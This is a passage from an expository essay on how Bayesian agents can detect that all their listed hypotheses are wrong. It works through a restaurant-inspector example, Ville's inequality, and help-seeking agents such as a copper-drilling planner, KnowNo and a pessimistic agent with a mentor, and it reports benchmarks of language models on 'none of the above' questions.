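| 200 | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.62 |
| 300 | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.98 |

After 50 dishes, an inspector using the fair-coin stand-in would put the probability of the careless kitchen at 99.5% and that of "something else" at one in a billion, even though "something else" is true. She would have been more cautious without a catch-all, because she could not have taken reassurance from its tiny probability.

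With the unknown rate, the share passes one half after roughly 185 dishes. It takes that long partly because the stand-in starts 99 to 1 behind, a deficit of 4.6 nats. The stand-in also spreads its predictions over every possible rate, so after 185 dishes it has assigned the results only about an eighteenth of the probability that a hypothesis of exactly 10% would have, which adds 2.9 nats. The careless kitchen started with only half of the explicit probability, which reduces the deficit by 0.7 nats. The stand-in makes up the remaining 6.8 nats at 0.037 per dish. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% would delay the crossing by fewer than 70 dishes, to about 250.

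The share also depends on luck. If 22 of the 185 strips were positive, which is well within the ordinary range for a 10% kitchen, the share would be only 8%, whereas with 15 positives it would be 96%.

### What decides whether the share grows

These results follow a general rule. Write D for the divergence per observation from the true process. In the long run,

ln(odds of the catch-all) / (number of observations) → D(best explicit hypothesis) − D(stand-in)

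The share grows steadily only if the stand-in predicts better than the best stated hypothesis, however wrong that hypothesis is.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proves a rule of this kind for cases where every hypothesis is false and each observation may depend on earlier ones. A hypothesis loses posterior probability exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its divergence and the smallest divergence of any hypothesis. The proof assumes that each hypothesis's average log-likelihood converges over time, and that the prior gives little weight to hypotheses that fit the early data by accident, such as one on which the sequence seen so far will repeat forever. Such hypotheses resemble the theories tailored to twenty coin tosses that stopped the open-minded Bayesian from converging. Shalizi points out that some of these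 conditions also depend on the true process, so nobody can check them from the prior alone.

He came to these results through an analogy with natural selection, in which hypotheses are competing types and likelihood is fitness. Each update raises the share of the types whose fitness is above the current average. This explains why a share can rise briefly and then vanish. If the first dish from the 10% kitchen tests positive, the fair-coin share jumps from 1% to 4.6%, because the inspector's two hypotheses together gave that result a probability of 0.105. Over many dishes, the careless-kitchen hypothesis comes to dominate the average, and the fair coin's overall fitness falls below it.

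When the true hypothesis is on the list, the lowest divergence is zero, so no stand-in can have a lower one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a stronger result for a countable list of models that includes the true one. With probability one, either a model's predictions converge to those of the true model or its weight falls to zero.

A stand-in's share can also shrink toward zero when every hypothesis on the list is false. Shalizi's example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are all the models in which the next digit depends on some fixed number of previous digits and both digits always have some probability. None of them is true, because no fixed number of previous digits is always enough to tell whether a block has an odd or even number of 1s so far. But models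 with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the truth, so the smallest divergence is zero. The learner's predictions therefore converge to the right ones, and the share of any stand-in that predicts worse by a fixed amount per digit shrinks toward zero. The learner will still always wrongly hold that a single 1 can appear between two 0s.

The unknown-rate stand-in's share can also shrink when the inspector's listed hypotheses are much further from the truth. Suppose that a bad batch of eggs infects all five dishes on one visit in five, and that the kitchen is spotless on the other visits. Then 20% of the dishes are infected, exactly as the careless hypothesis predicts. The stand-in converges on this rate too, but it loses share because it also spread its probability over all the other rates. After five visits, one of them bad, its share has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, and after a hundred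 such visits it would be about 0.09%. Yet the careless hypothesis is plainly wrong, since it predicts five positives on one visit in 3,125 and she has been seeing them on one visit in five.

She would have noticed with a stand-in that counts the positives per visit, starting with the six possible counts equally probable and adjusting to their frequencies. Its share would have reached 81% after the first five visits. Cox argued in 1959 that choosing a test is much the same as choosing alternatives, and the same applies here because the share responds only to the kinds of failure that the stand-in can predict.

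Under this rule, the share grows slowly when the best stated hypothesis is nearly right. If the kitchen infected 19% of its dishes, the careless hypothesis would again be false, but it would take more than 28,000 dishes for the unknown-rate share to reach one half. The delay would rarely matter to an inspector, because hardly any decision depends on whether the rate is 19% or 20%. Shalizi also proves that the closer the best hypothesis is to the truth, the closer the learner's predictions must eventually be to it.

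### False alarms when the list is right

The catch-all's share can also grow when one of the stated hypotheses is true but the evidence happens to be unusual. There is a simple limit on how often this happens.

Let L be the probability that the stand-in gives to the results so far, divided by the probability that the explicit list gives them. Before any test, L is 1. Suppose the list gives the next strip a probability m of turning positive and the stand-in gives it s. A positive multiplies L by s/m, and a negative multiplies it by (1 − s)/(1 − m). If the list is right, these happen with probabilities m and 1 − m, so the average multiplier is

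m × s/m + (1 − m) × (1 − s)/(1 − m) = s + (1 − s) = 1

L therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and only makes fair bets. The French mathematician Jean Ville studied such processes in his 1939 thesis, which, according to *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009), brought them into probability theory. Ville's inequality limits how rich the gambler can ever get:

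P(L ever reaches K) ≤ 1/K

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates this with a gambler making fair bets, who has at most an even chance of ever doubling their money, however long the game lasts.

A share that starts at 1% can pass one half only if L exceeds 99. If the explicit list is right, the probability of this is at most 1/99, no matter how many dishes the inspector tests or how often she looks. For a share that starts at 0.1%, the probability is at most 1/999. A smaller prior share makes false alarms rarer, but the inspector then has to test more dishes to detect a real failure.

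"The list is right" here means that the results come from one of the two kitchens, with each equally likely beforehand. If the inspector wants a guarantee for careless kitchens alone, the limit doubles to 2/K, because any set of results is at least half as probable under the list as under the careless hypothesis. For a true hypothesis with a prior of w, the limit is 1/(wK), so it guarantees little when the true hypothesis was on the list but had a very low prior.

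The inequality is exact only if L can land right on K, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. With strips, L jumps past K. If the inspector compares the fair coin with the careless kitchen alone, each positive multiplies L by 2.5, so L is between 99 and 248 when it first reaches 99. The true chance of a false alarm is then between 1 in 248 and 1 in 99. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the limit "quite tight" in practice. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, give a formula for the gap, which lets an inspector lower the threshold without allowing more false alarms.

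The stand-in may adapt to past results, as the unknown rate does. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the fair-bet property for posterior odds of this type. But the inspector has to fix the method before she sees the results it will predict. If she waits for five positives and then chooses "every strip turns positive", L is 6,250, and she could have made L large after any other sequence by choosing a stand-in to match. On a related point, *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality doesn't entitle anyone to change the experiment or the bet midway.

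The limit also covers only false alarms, not missed ones. It still holds for the fair-coin stand-in in the 10% kitchen, even though the alarm there almost never sounds when it should.

### An agent that plans where to drill

The fullest example of an artificial agent with a stand-in comes from mineral exploration. In *Intelligent prospector v2.0*, Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that chooses where to drill for copper. In 2023 it helped KoBold Metals, a mining company where several of the researchers worked, map an exceptionally rich deposit in Zambia. They couldn't publish the details of that case, so they tested the agent on simulated deposits with similar geology.

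Each deposit is a map of 32 by 32 cells, each with an ore thickness and grade. The ore is thicker inside a graben, a block of rock that has sunk between faults, and richer inside zones that copper-bearing fluids have altered. The agent has four hypotheses, which combine one or two grabens with one or two altered zones. None of them specifies where these features are. A borehole shows the thickness and grade at one spot. After each hole, the agent updates its probabilities and either drills again, abandons the deposit, or commits to developing a mine.

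Mern and colleagues expected that all the geologists' hypotheses would often be wrong in practice. The agent could not detect this by waiting for their probabilities to reach zero, because the hypotheses use bell curves, which give every reading some probability. Nor was a low likelihood enough to show that a hypothesis was wrong, since a long series of readings is extremely improbable even under the true one. The agent needed something to compare the likelihoods with.

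They added a "null" hypothesis, in which thickness and grade vary at random, with no spatial pattern. Real geology always has some pattern, so the null is certainly false. That makes it useful, because a geological hypothesis that predicts the boreholes worse than the null does must be seriously wrong. Savage wanted "something else" to have a probability that one could sincerely believe. Here the null stands in for "something else", although nobody believes it, and nobody has to choose a prior share for it because the agent compares likelihoods.

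In the plotted run, two of the false hypotheses fell behind the null after 2 boreholes and the third after 7. The true hypothesis stayed ahead throughout.

The main experiments used 17 simulated deposits, all with two grabens and two altered zones. The conventional plan used for comparison was to drill 36 holes in a six-by-six grid and then decide whether to mine. Given all four hypotheses, the agent decided just as accurately with fewer than half as many holes. The three false hypotheses evidently did little harm as long as the true one was also on the list.

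Mern and colleagues then removed the true hypothesis. In one run without the null, the agent had no hypothesis with a second altered zone. It concluded that the ore wasn't worth mining and abandoned a very profitable deposit. This is the inspector's problem with the stakes reversed, since she would close a restaurant that might be clean.

When the null hypothesis was included, it became more probable than all the remaining hypotheses, and on average this took fewer holes when the agent chose where to drill than when the holes followed the grid. Mern and colleagues add that drilling on a grid with this spacing can't reveal that every hypothesis is false. The agent was only trying to make money, but the holes that would most affect the decision to mine also tended to show that its hypotheses about the deposit were wrong.

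The null had an important advantage, though, because Mern and colleagues chose its distributions to produce histograms similar to those of the true deposit. It had roughly the right range of thicknesses and grades and lacked only their arrangement. A null with ranges ten times too wide for both quantities would have given each hole's readings about a hundredth of the probability that this one did. After seven holes, its likelihood would have been lower by a factor of about 10¹⁴, and hypotheses much worse than the ones in the experiment could have remained more probable than the null.

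In the field, they suggest, the range could come from earlier drilling. That is realistic in the Zambian Copperbelt, which geologists have studied for more than a century, but less so in a region where nobody has drilled. The experiments therefore show that a stand-in can expose false ideas about where the ore lies when the rough range of values is already known. They are weaker evidence that it can do so when the values are also unexpected.

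The alarm has no exact threshold. Mern and colleagues treat the geologists as mistaken when the null's likelihood becomes "much larger" than those of their hypotheses. Ville's inequality could supply one. If the null's likelihood had to reach 100 times the weighted average of the four hypotheses' likelihoods, the alarm would sound at most 1% of the time when the list was right, provided someone had fixed the null before drilling began.

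When the alarm sounds, the agent asks the geologists for new hypotheses, which they can base on the boreholes drilled so far. Mern and colleagues wrote that "there is currently no AI that can magically invent new hypotheses".

### Systems that propose the missing hypothesis

Jef Caers, one of the agent's designers, has since recommended a different test in *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (2025). Geologists would simulate data from all their hypotheses and reject the whole set if none of the simulations resembled the real data. This is close to the model checks of Gelman and Shalizi, and it needs no stand-in. Caers still leaves it to people to revise the hypotheses after a rejection.

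Other recent planning methods don't address the problem at this stage. The base case of *Adaptive mine planning under geological uncertainty* (2026) generates 100 possible ore bodies from one statistical model, hides one as the truth and gives the planner the other 99, so the planner's model is right by construction. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026) describes ranking boreholes by how much each would reduce uncertainty on average when simulated in a set of plausible models. A hole doesn't rank higher because it might show that all the models are wrong.

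Outside geology, researchers have begun to use language models to supply the missing hypotheses. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that looks for equations governing an experiment. It keeps a pool of candidate equations, weighs them by Bayes' rule and chooses experiments for which their predictions differ. If the best equation's predictions miss the results by more than a set limit, the system prompts a language model for new equations, fits them to all the data so far and drops the weakest. It can therefore respond to signs that its current equations are inadequate without reserving any probability for unknown ones.

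Murphy tested it on simulated enzyme reactions whose speed can depend on seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. The method began with three measurements and nine standard equations, plus up to a dozen suggestions from the language model, and then chose 22 more experiments. In one run, poor predictions triggered requests for new equations after the 6th and 15th experiments. The second request produced an equation that sharply reduced the error.

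*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also does without the alarm. Its system asks a language model for new equations after every experiment, whether or not the old ones are failing, and gives it a record of where the current equations miss the data. Like Lindley's posteriors, the system's probabilities hold only within the current list. On four sets of simulated problems, it predicted better than the other systems tested. This approach suits cases where a new hypothesis takes only a few calls to a language model. A mining company that has to call in its geologists would probably still want evidence that its current hypotheses are failing before it asks for new ones.

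Two further systems treat doubt about whether the list of hypotheses is complete separately from the probabilities of the hypotheses on it. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) updates probabilities for the hypotheses its agent has explored, and uses observations that conflict with them to choose unexplored directions. *EvoBelief* (2026) treats a failed prediction as a sign that an agent's beliefs about its surroundings are wrong, and may keep rival explanations until later evidence decides between them. Both are closer to Wenmackers and Romeijn, who include a catch-all hypothesis without giving it a numerical probability, than to Savage.

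A new hypothesis can also be wrong. In one of Murphy's simulated reactions, the speed keeps rising with the amount of starting chemical. After 15 experiments, the system had settled on an equation in which the speed levels off. Its prediction error was 0.115, more than twice the maximum of 0.05 for a pass, while a rival system had an error of 0.018.

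## Can a growing share tell an agent when to ask for help?

An agent whose explicit hypotheses are all wrong may still be able to ask someone who knows more. Asking takes time and money, so the agent has to decide how large the share of probability on "something else" must be before it asks.

### The price of asking

Suppose that asking costs c and that the helper always puts a wrong list right. Acting without asking costs nothing extra if the truth is on the list and loses L if it isn't. If the catch-all has a share of s, acting has an expected loss of s × L, so the agent should ask when

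s > c / L

Suppose a laboratory will retest the inspector's dishes for $200, and wrongly closing a restaurant costs $10,000. She should then ask for a retest whenever the share is above 2%. After five positives, the share is 66% under one of her vague stand-ins and 91% under the other. Both are far above 2%, so she should ask regardless of which stand-in is better.

But L is as hard to justify as the likelihood x was. The $10,000 is what she loses if the strips are bad and the kitchen is clean. If "something else" turns out to be a bad batch of eggs, closing the restaurant was right and she loses nothing. If it turns out to be something worse that leaked into the whole street's water, treating it as one kitchen's carelessness could cost millions. L is an average over all such cases, and she has no weights for them.

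The size of L can change what she does. If L were $1 million, the threshold would be 0.02%. With the fair-coin stand-in and a starting share of 1%, even five negative strips leave the share at 0.05%, so she would send the dishes from every spotless kitchen to the laboratory. She can avoid this if she knows an upper limit on the possible loss, which she might for a restaurant. Such a limit is much harder to identify for an artificial agent that can do many different things.

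### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that allows for unknown losses by being pessimistic. It has a countable list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow from its actions, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step it does the following:

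1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they hold more than a fraction β of the total, such as 95%.
2. For each policy it could follow, it works out the expected future reward under every model it has taken and keeps the lowest figure.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest figure is highest. That figure is its pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
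5. It lets the mentor act if the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. With β at 95%, the agent considers the first two. If one policy would earn 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while another would earn 0.6 and 0.5, the agent prefers the second. The 4% model has no influence, whatever it predicts.

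Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of its asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The argument uses a variant of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can separate the two, so their probabilities stay in the same ratio, r. If β is high enough for the agent to take this variant into account, any action that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks. If w is the prior probability of the true model,

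P(the agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (r × w)

If w is 0.1 and r is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.999999. The mentor can relax this requirement by acting alone for a while at the start so that the agent can gather evidence for the true model.

This is a clever way round the missing L, since nobody has to describe the catastrophe in advance. The list only has to include a disaster variant for every event that a program with limited time and memory could recognise. But every variant is an explicit hypothesis, and the guarantee also requires the true model to be on the list. If it isn't, w is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter argue that a list of all computable models would make this assumption harmless, but no computer could run such an agent. They also cite a 2019 result by Kosoy for an agent with an expert mentor, which requires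 a finite list containing the true model. Ebtekar and Cohen still assumed that the true model is on the list for their 2026 agent.

Cohen and Hutter don't put a catch-all on the list, but we can infer from their definitions what it would do. Suppose nobody can limit how badly any action might turn out if "something else" is true. Every action then has a worst-case value of zero under the catch-all. If the agent takes the catch-all into account, every policy has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent asks for help at every step. If the agent leaves it out, the catch-all has no effect.

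With β at 95%, a catch-all with a fixed share of 10% is always included, because the explicit models total only 90%. A catch-all fixed at 1% is excluded once the models ranked above it total more than 95%, and after that the agent never asks for help because of it. If the share changes with the evidence, the agent switches between always asking and never asking. The remaining 5% then plays the same role as c/L, although nobody derived it from the cost of asking or the size of the loss.

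Such an agent would also ask for help as readily before making tea as before opening a dam, since both have a value of zero under the catch-all. To tell them apart, someone has to specify which actions do limited harm even if every model is wrong. Stopping is usually such an action for a robot arm on a workbench, but not for an aircraft in flight.

### A planner with an unlisted option

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that includes a catch-all option. For example, a person might tell the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model suggests four next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". It shuffles the five, labels them A to E and asks the language model which is correct. The probabilities the model gives to the five letters serve as scores.

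Ren and colleagues don't trust the raw scores, so they use a technique called conformal prediction to set a cut-off from 400 example scenarios for which they know the right option. If they want the right plan 85% of the time, they choose a cut-off that the right option's score reached in slightly more than 85% of the examples. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the cut-off. If only one does, the robot carries it out. If several do, it asks a person to choose, and the person supplies the step if the right one wasn't listed.

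The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, because a planner with worse scores asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E. To get about the same proportion of plans right, KnowNo would have asked for help in 86% of the kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

| Task | Target for right plans | Task success without help | Task success with KnowNo | How often the robot asked |
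|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 75% | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps, at least once in 92% of trials |
| Fetching and disposing of things in an office kitchen | 85% | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |

In the kitchen trials, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but sometimes failed to carry it out. A simpler method kept adding options until their scores reached a set total. It had the right plan just as often and asked for help in 81% of these trials. The help rates are high partly because Ren and colleagues deliberately wrote ambiguous instructions.

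KnowNo asks mostly because it can't choose between options, not because "an option not listed here" scores high. If one wrong step scores well and everything else falls below the cut-off, the robot goes ahead without asking. The target already allows for these errors because the examples show how often they happen, provided that new scenarios come from the same source as the examples. The Good–Turing estimate relies on the same assumption, which fails when the robot moves to a house unlike any in the examples. Ren and colleagues also point out that their guarantee assumes the language model has a complete description of the scene. If the camera missed the metal bowl, none of the scores would reflect it.

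### Pushes that no hypothesis explains

A robot can also watch for signs that its whole list is failing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, worked with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee while a person guides it. The robot tries to infer what the person cares about. Its hypotheses are different weightings of three features: how smoothly and directly the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. Each weighting gives every possible movement a cost, and the probability of the person's movement is proportional to

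exp(−b × cost)

The number b measures how closely the person seems to be following that weighting. If b is large, the person almost always chooses the movement the weighting rates best. If b is zero, all movements are equally probable. The robot estimates b together with the weights, and if b is low for every weighting, it can signal a problem. A hypothesis with b = 0 favours no particular movement, so it acts as a vague stand-in for "something else", and the robot can detect that its list is failing without a separate entry for that.

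Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to show the robot how to move the cup from a shelf to the table. When the task was to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weighting with a high b. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, for which the robot had no feature, b was low for every weighting.

The researchers then changed the starting position, so that some people's routes away from their bodies also led away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop. It didn't detect that distance from the body was missing from its features, because distance from the laptop happened to vary with it. The robot made the opposite error with the table. By its measure, the best way to keep a cup low was to push it down at once, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration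 therefore looked poorly explained even though the robot already had the right feature, and it needed all twelve demonstrations to identify that feature.

A robot that someone pushes in the middle of a task has less time to calculate. Bobu and colleagues had it compare the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

b ≈ constant / (strength of the push² − strength of the gentlest push²)

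Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table, so b is high. If somebody twists the cup upright and it happens to drop a little, there was a much easier way to lower it, so b is low and the robot learns less from the twist.

They tested this with another twelve people. When the person was correcting the cup's tilt, which the robot's model didn't include, the robot made fewer wrong inferences about the table than a robot that learned from every push. When the model included the relevant feature, the two robots performed about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the first robot, but they didn't rate it significantly higher on doing the task as they wanted.

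Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person should stop and ask when no hypothesis fits. Their user study tested only discounting, in which the robot gives less weight to pushes that its hypotheses explain poorly, so it has no help rate to compare with KnowNo's. Discounting seems a poor substitute for asking, because a push that fits none of the hypotheses is the person's best chance to tell the robot about something it has missed. A robot that disregards the push will go on carrying the cup at an angle. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a longer list of features makes such pushes harder to recognise, since one of the features will more often explain them by chance.

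### Taking away the right answer

Language models can choose an option such as "none of the above", so researchers can test them directly by removing the right answer. *None of the Others* (2025), an early version of this test, reported that accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5%, depending on the model.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in medical examination questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now right for 68 of them. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 mathematics questions, told the models that there might be no valid option and let them abstain. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) includes 115 medical questions for which "None of the above" is correct. These questions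 differ from the ordinary ones, so the last row of the table is only a rough comparison.

| Model | Test | Correct when the answer was listed | Correct when it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | Same | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Same | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | Kim and Jung | 98% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Same | 97% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Same | 96% | 90% |
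| GPT-6 Sol | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho | 95% | 74% |

In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. The other three models, which are not in the table, lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Newer reasoning models still show a drop, but a smaller one than most models showed in early 2025.

Ignorance doesn't explain all of these errors. Kim and Jung looked separately at the questions that each model had answered correctly every time when the correct answer was listed. When it wasn't listed, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10% of those cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19%.

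They also varied the penalty for a wrong choice, which bears on the c/L rule. A right answer earned 4 points and abstaining earned none, a kind of scoring they trace to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that may decline to answer. With penalties of half a point, 1 point and 2 points, a model should choose an option only when its probability of being right is above 1/9, 1/5 and 1/3 respectively. The six models they tested hardly reacted to the change. On questions it could solve, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of cases at the three penalties. The fault may lie in the models' probabilities rather than in a failure to consider the penalty, since a model that was 90% sure of its wrong option should have chosen it at all three.

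The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option in 31% of the cases it could solve. Adding that there might be no valid option reduced this to 9%. Exam questions nearly always have a right answer, so a model may reasonably treat a question as having one unless told otherwise. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave "all other problems" too little probability even after a warning.

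### Harder cases

Results are worse on harder questions. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave models descriptions of patients, many with rare diseases, and lists of up to 18 possible diagnoses. In 18 of the 70 cases, the right diagnosis wasn't on the list. After the researchers added "None of the above" to every list, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in those 18 cases, with or without reasoning. A model called Laya chose it in nine of them, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was listed, so its choice was little evidence that the diagnosis was missing.

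GPT-6 Sol had recognised about three quarters of the missing answers in the other medical test. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can reject a list fairly easily if it already knows what should be on it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, found some support for this using questions about videos. Models were more likely to notice that the correct answer was missing if they had chosen it when it was listed, but even then they usually failed to notice. Prompting one model, Qwen3-VL, to check each option in turn raised its detection rate from 17% to 48%. Showing models more frames of the video made them better at answering ordinary questions but worse at noticing that the answer was missing.

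How often a model chooses "none of the above" also depends on the other options. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose it in 93% to 100% of lists made up of random wrong choices. They chose it in only 7% to 37% of lists for cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the wrong choices belonged to the case.

This kind of alarm therefore works best when the listed answers are absurd and the agent already knows the correct answer missing from the list, but the catch-all is meant for cases where the listed explanations are plausible and the true one hasn't occurred to the agent.

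A correct "none of the above" can mislead when the model's explanation doesn't support it. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions. In English, several chose "none of the above" correctly more than 85% of the time, but their explanations supported the choice in only 8% to 30% of cases.

Models also rarely answer "I don't know", even when they should. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's test included 162 questions for which "I don't know or cannot answer" was the correct choice, 100 of them about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol chose that answer for only 9% of the 162. According to *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty in fewer than 1% of cases on three sets of medical questions. A warning helps here too. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 4% of such questions without a warning, and for 44% to 52% when the prompt said that some questions might have no answer.

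### What a probability for "other" measures

Some recent models, such as Jev, which went on early release in September 2026, return only probabilities for a list of options, with no text. If the list has no entry for "other", the probabilities still add up to one, as the inspector's did for her two kitchens. In the 18 rheumatology cases with no right diagnosis, six of the nine model set-ups gave at least one wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.9 or more. A low top probability doesn't show that an explanation is missing either, since two good candidates on a complete list would also produce one.

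Adding a catch-all entry lets an agent express the doubt, but the share it gives that entry depends on the wording. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 arithmetic problems with five options, of which the last was always correct. The model got 17% right when the last option was "Something else", Savage's own phrase, and 32% when it was "None of the above". The two phrases mean the same thing here, so a posterior share should not have changed. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the wording.

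Such a probability seems to measure how well a phrase like "other" competes with the remaining answers, for a model that has seen many exams in which such phrases were rarely right. Bayes' rule needs an average over the unlisted explanations, which this probability doesn't provide. It may still be useful if we check it against past cases. Suppose a hospital finds 500 cases in which a model gave "other" between 3% and 5%, and the list turned out to be incomplete in 60 of them. The figure to compare with c/L is then 60/500, or 12%.

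The hospital would have to repeat this for each kind of task. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities matched its accuracy almost exactly on rheumatology examination questions. But on the patient descriptions, it gave its chosen diagnosis an average probability of 0.66 and was right half the time.

### When the alarm is worth having

An alarm has to come before the agent does something it can't undo. For example, the inspector's list doesn't include the kitchen that infects one dish in ten. If her stand-in for a kitchen with an unknown rate starts with a 1% share and a tenth of the strips turn positive, its share passes the 2% threshold after about 65 dishes, long before it reaches one half.

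The low threshold can cause false alarms. When the list is right, the share needs only a little bad luck to go from 1% to 2%, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of this to about one half. If she starts from 0.1% instead, the limit falls to about one in twenty, but the alarm in the bad kitchen comes after about 138 dishes. An agent that can wait for more data can use the smaller starting share, but one that has to act after five dishes will get either many false alarms or hardly any warning of a failure as mild as this one.

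False alarms can be tolerable even when they outnumber the true ones. Suppose the list is wrong on 4 visits in 100, and the alarm sounds on all 4 and on 5 of the other 96. Five of the nine alarms are then false, but following up all nine with laboratory tests costs $1,800 and prevents losses of $40,000.

All of this assumes that the helper can put things right. If the helper manages it with a probability of h, asking saves only h × L on average when the list is wrong, and the threshold becomes

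s > c / (h × L)

If h is one half, the inspector should ask when the catch-all's share exceeds 4%. If h is a tenth, the threshold rises to 20%. A colleague trained on the same two hypotheses would have an h near zero. KnowNo's users and the people pushing the robot arm know more than the robot almost by definition, because the robot is uncertain about what they want. Cohen and Hutter assume a mentor whose policy is worth following.

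In other fields the agent may know more than the people it could ask. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared models with readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 33 of the journal's published cases. On average, 31% of the readers' votes went to the correct diagnosis, while GPT-6 Sol was right about 82% of the time. The readers were volunteers of unknown expertise. They could still be useful, because h depends only on the cases in which the alarm sounds, and some readers may recognise the diseases that the model misses. To find out, an agent would need a record of the cases in which the alarm sounded.

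Sometimes nobody can help. In 1831 Brewster could have asked every physicist in Europe about the dark lines, but none could have explained them, because none of them knew about the structure of atoms. A growing share for the catch-all would still have been a reason to distrust both theories of light and to do more experiments.
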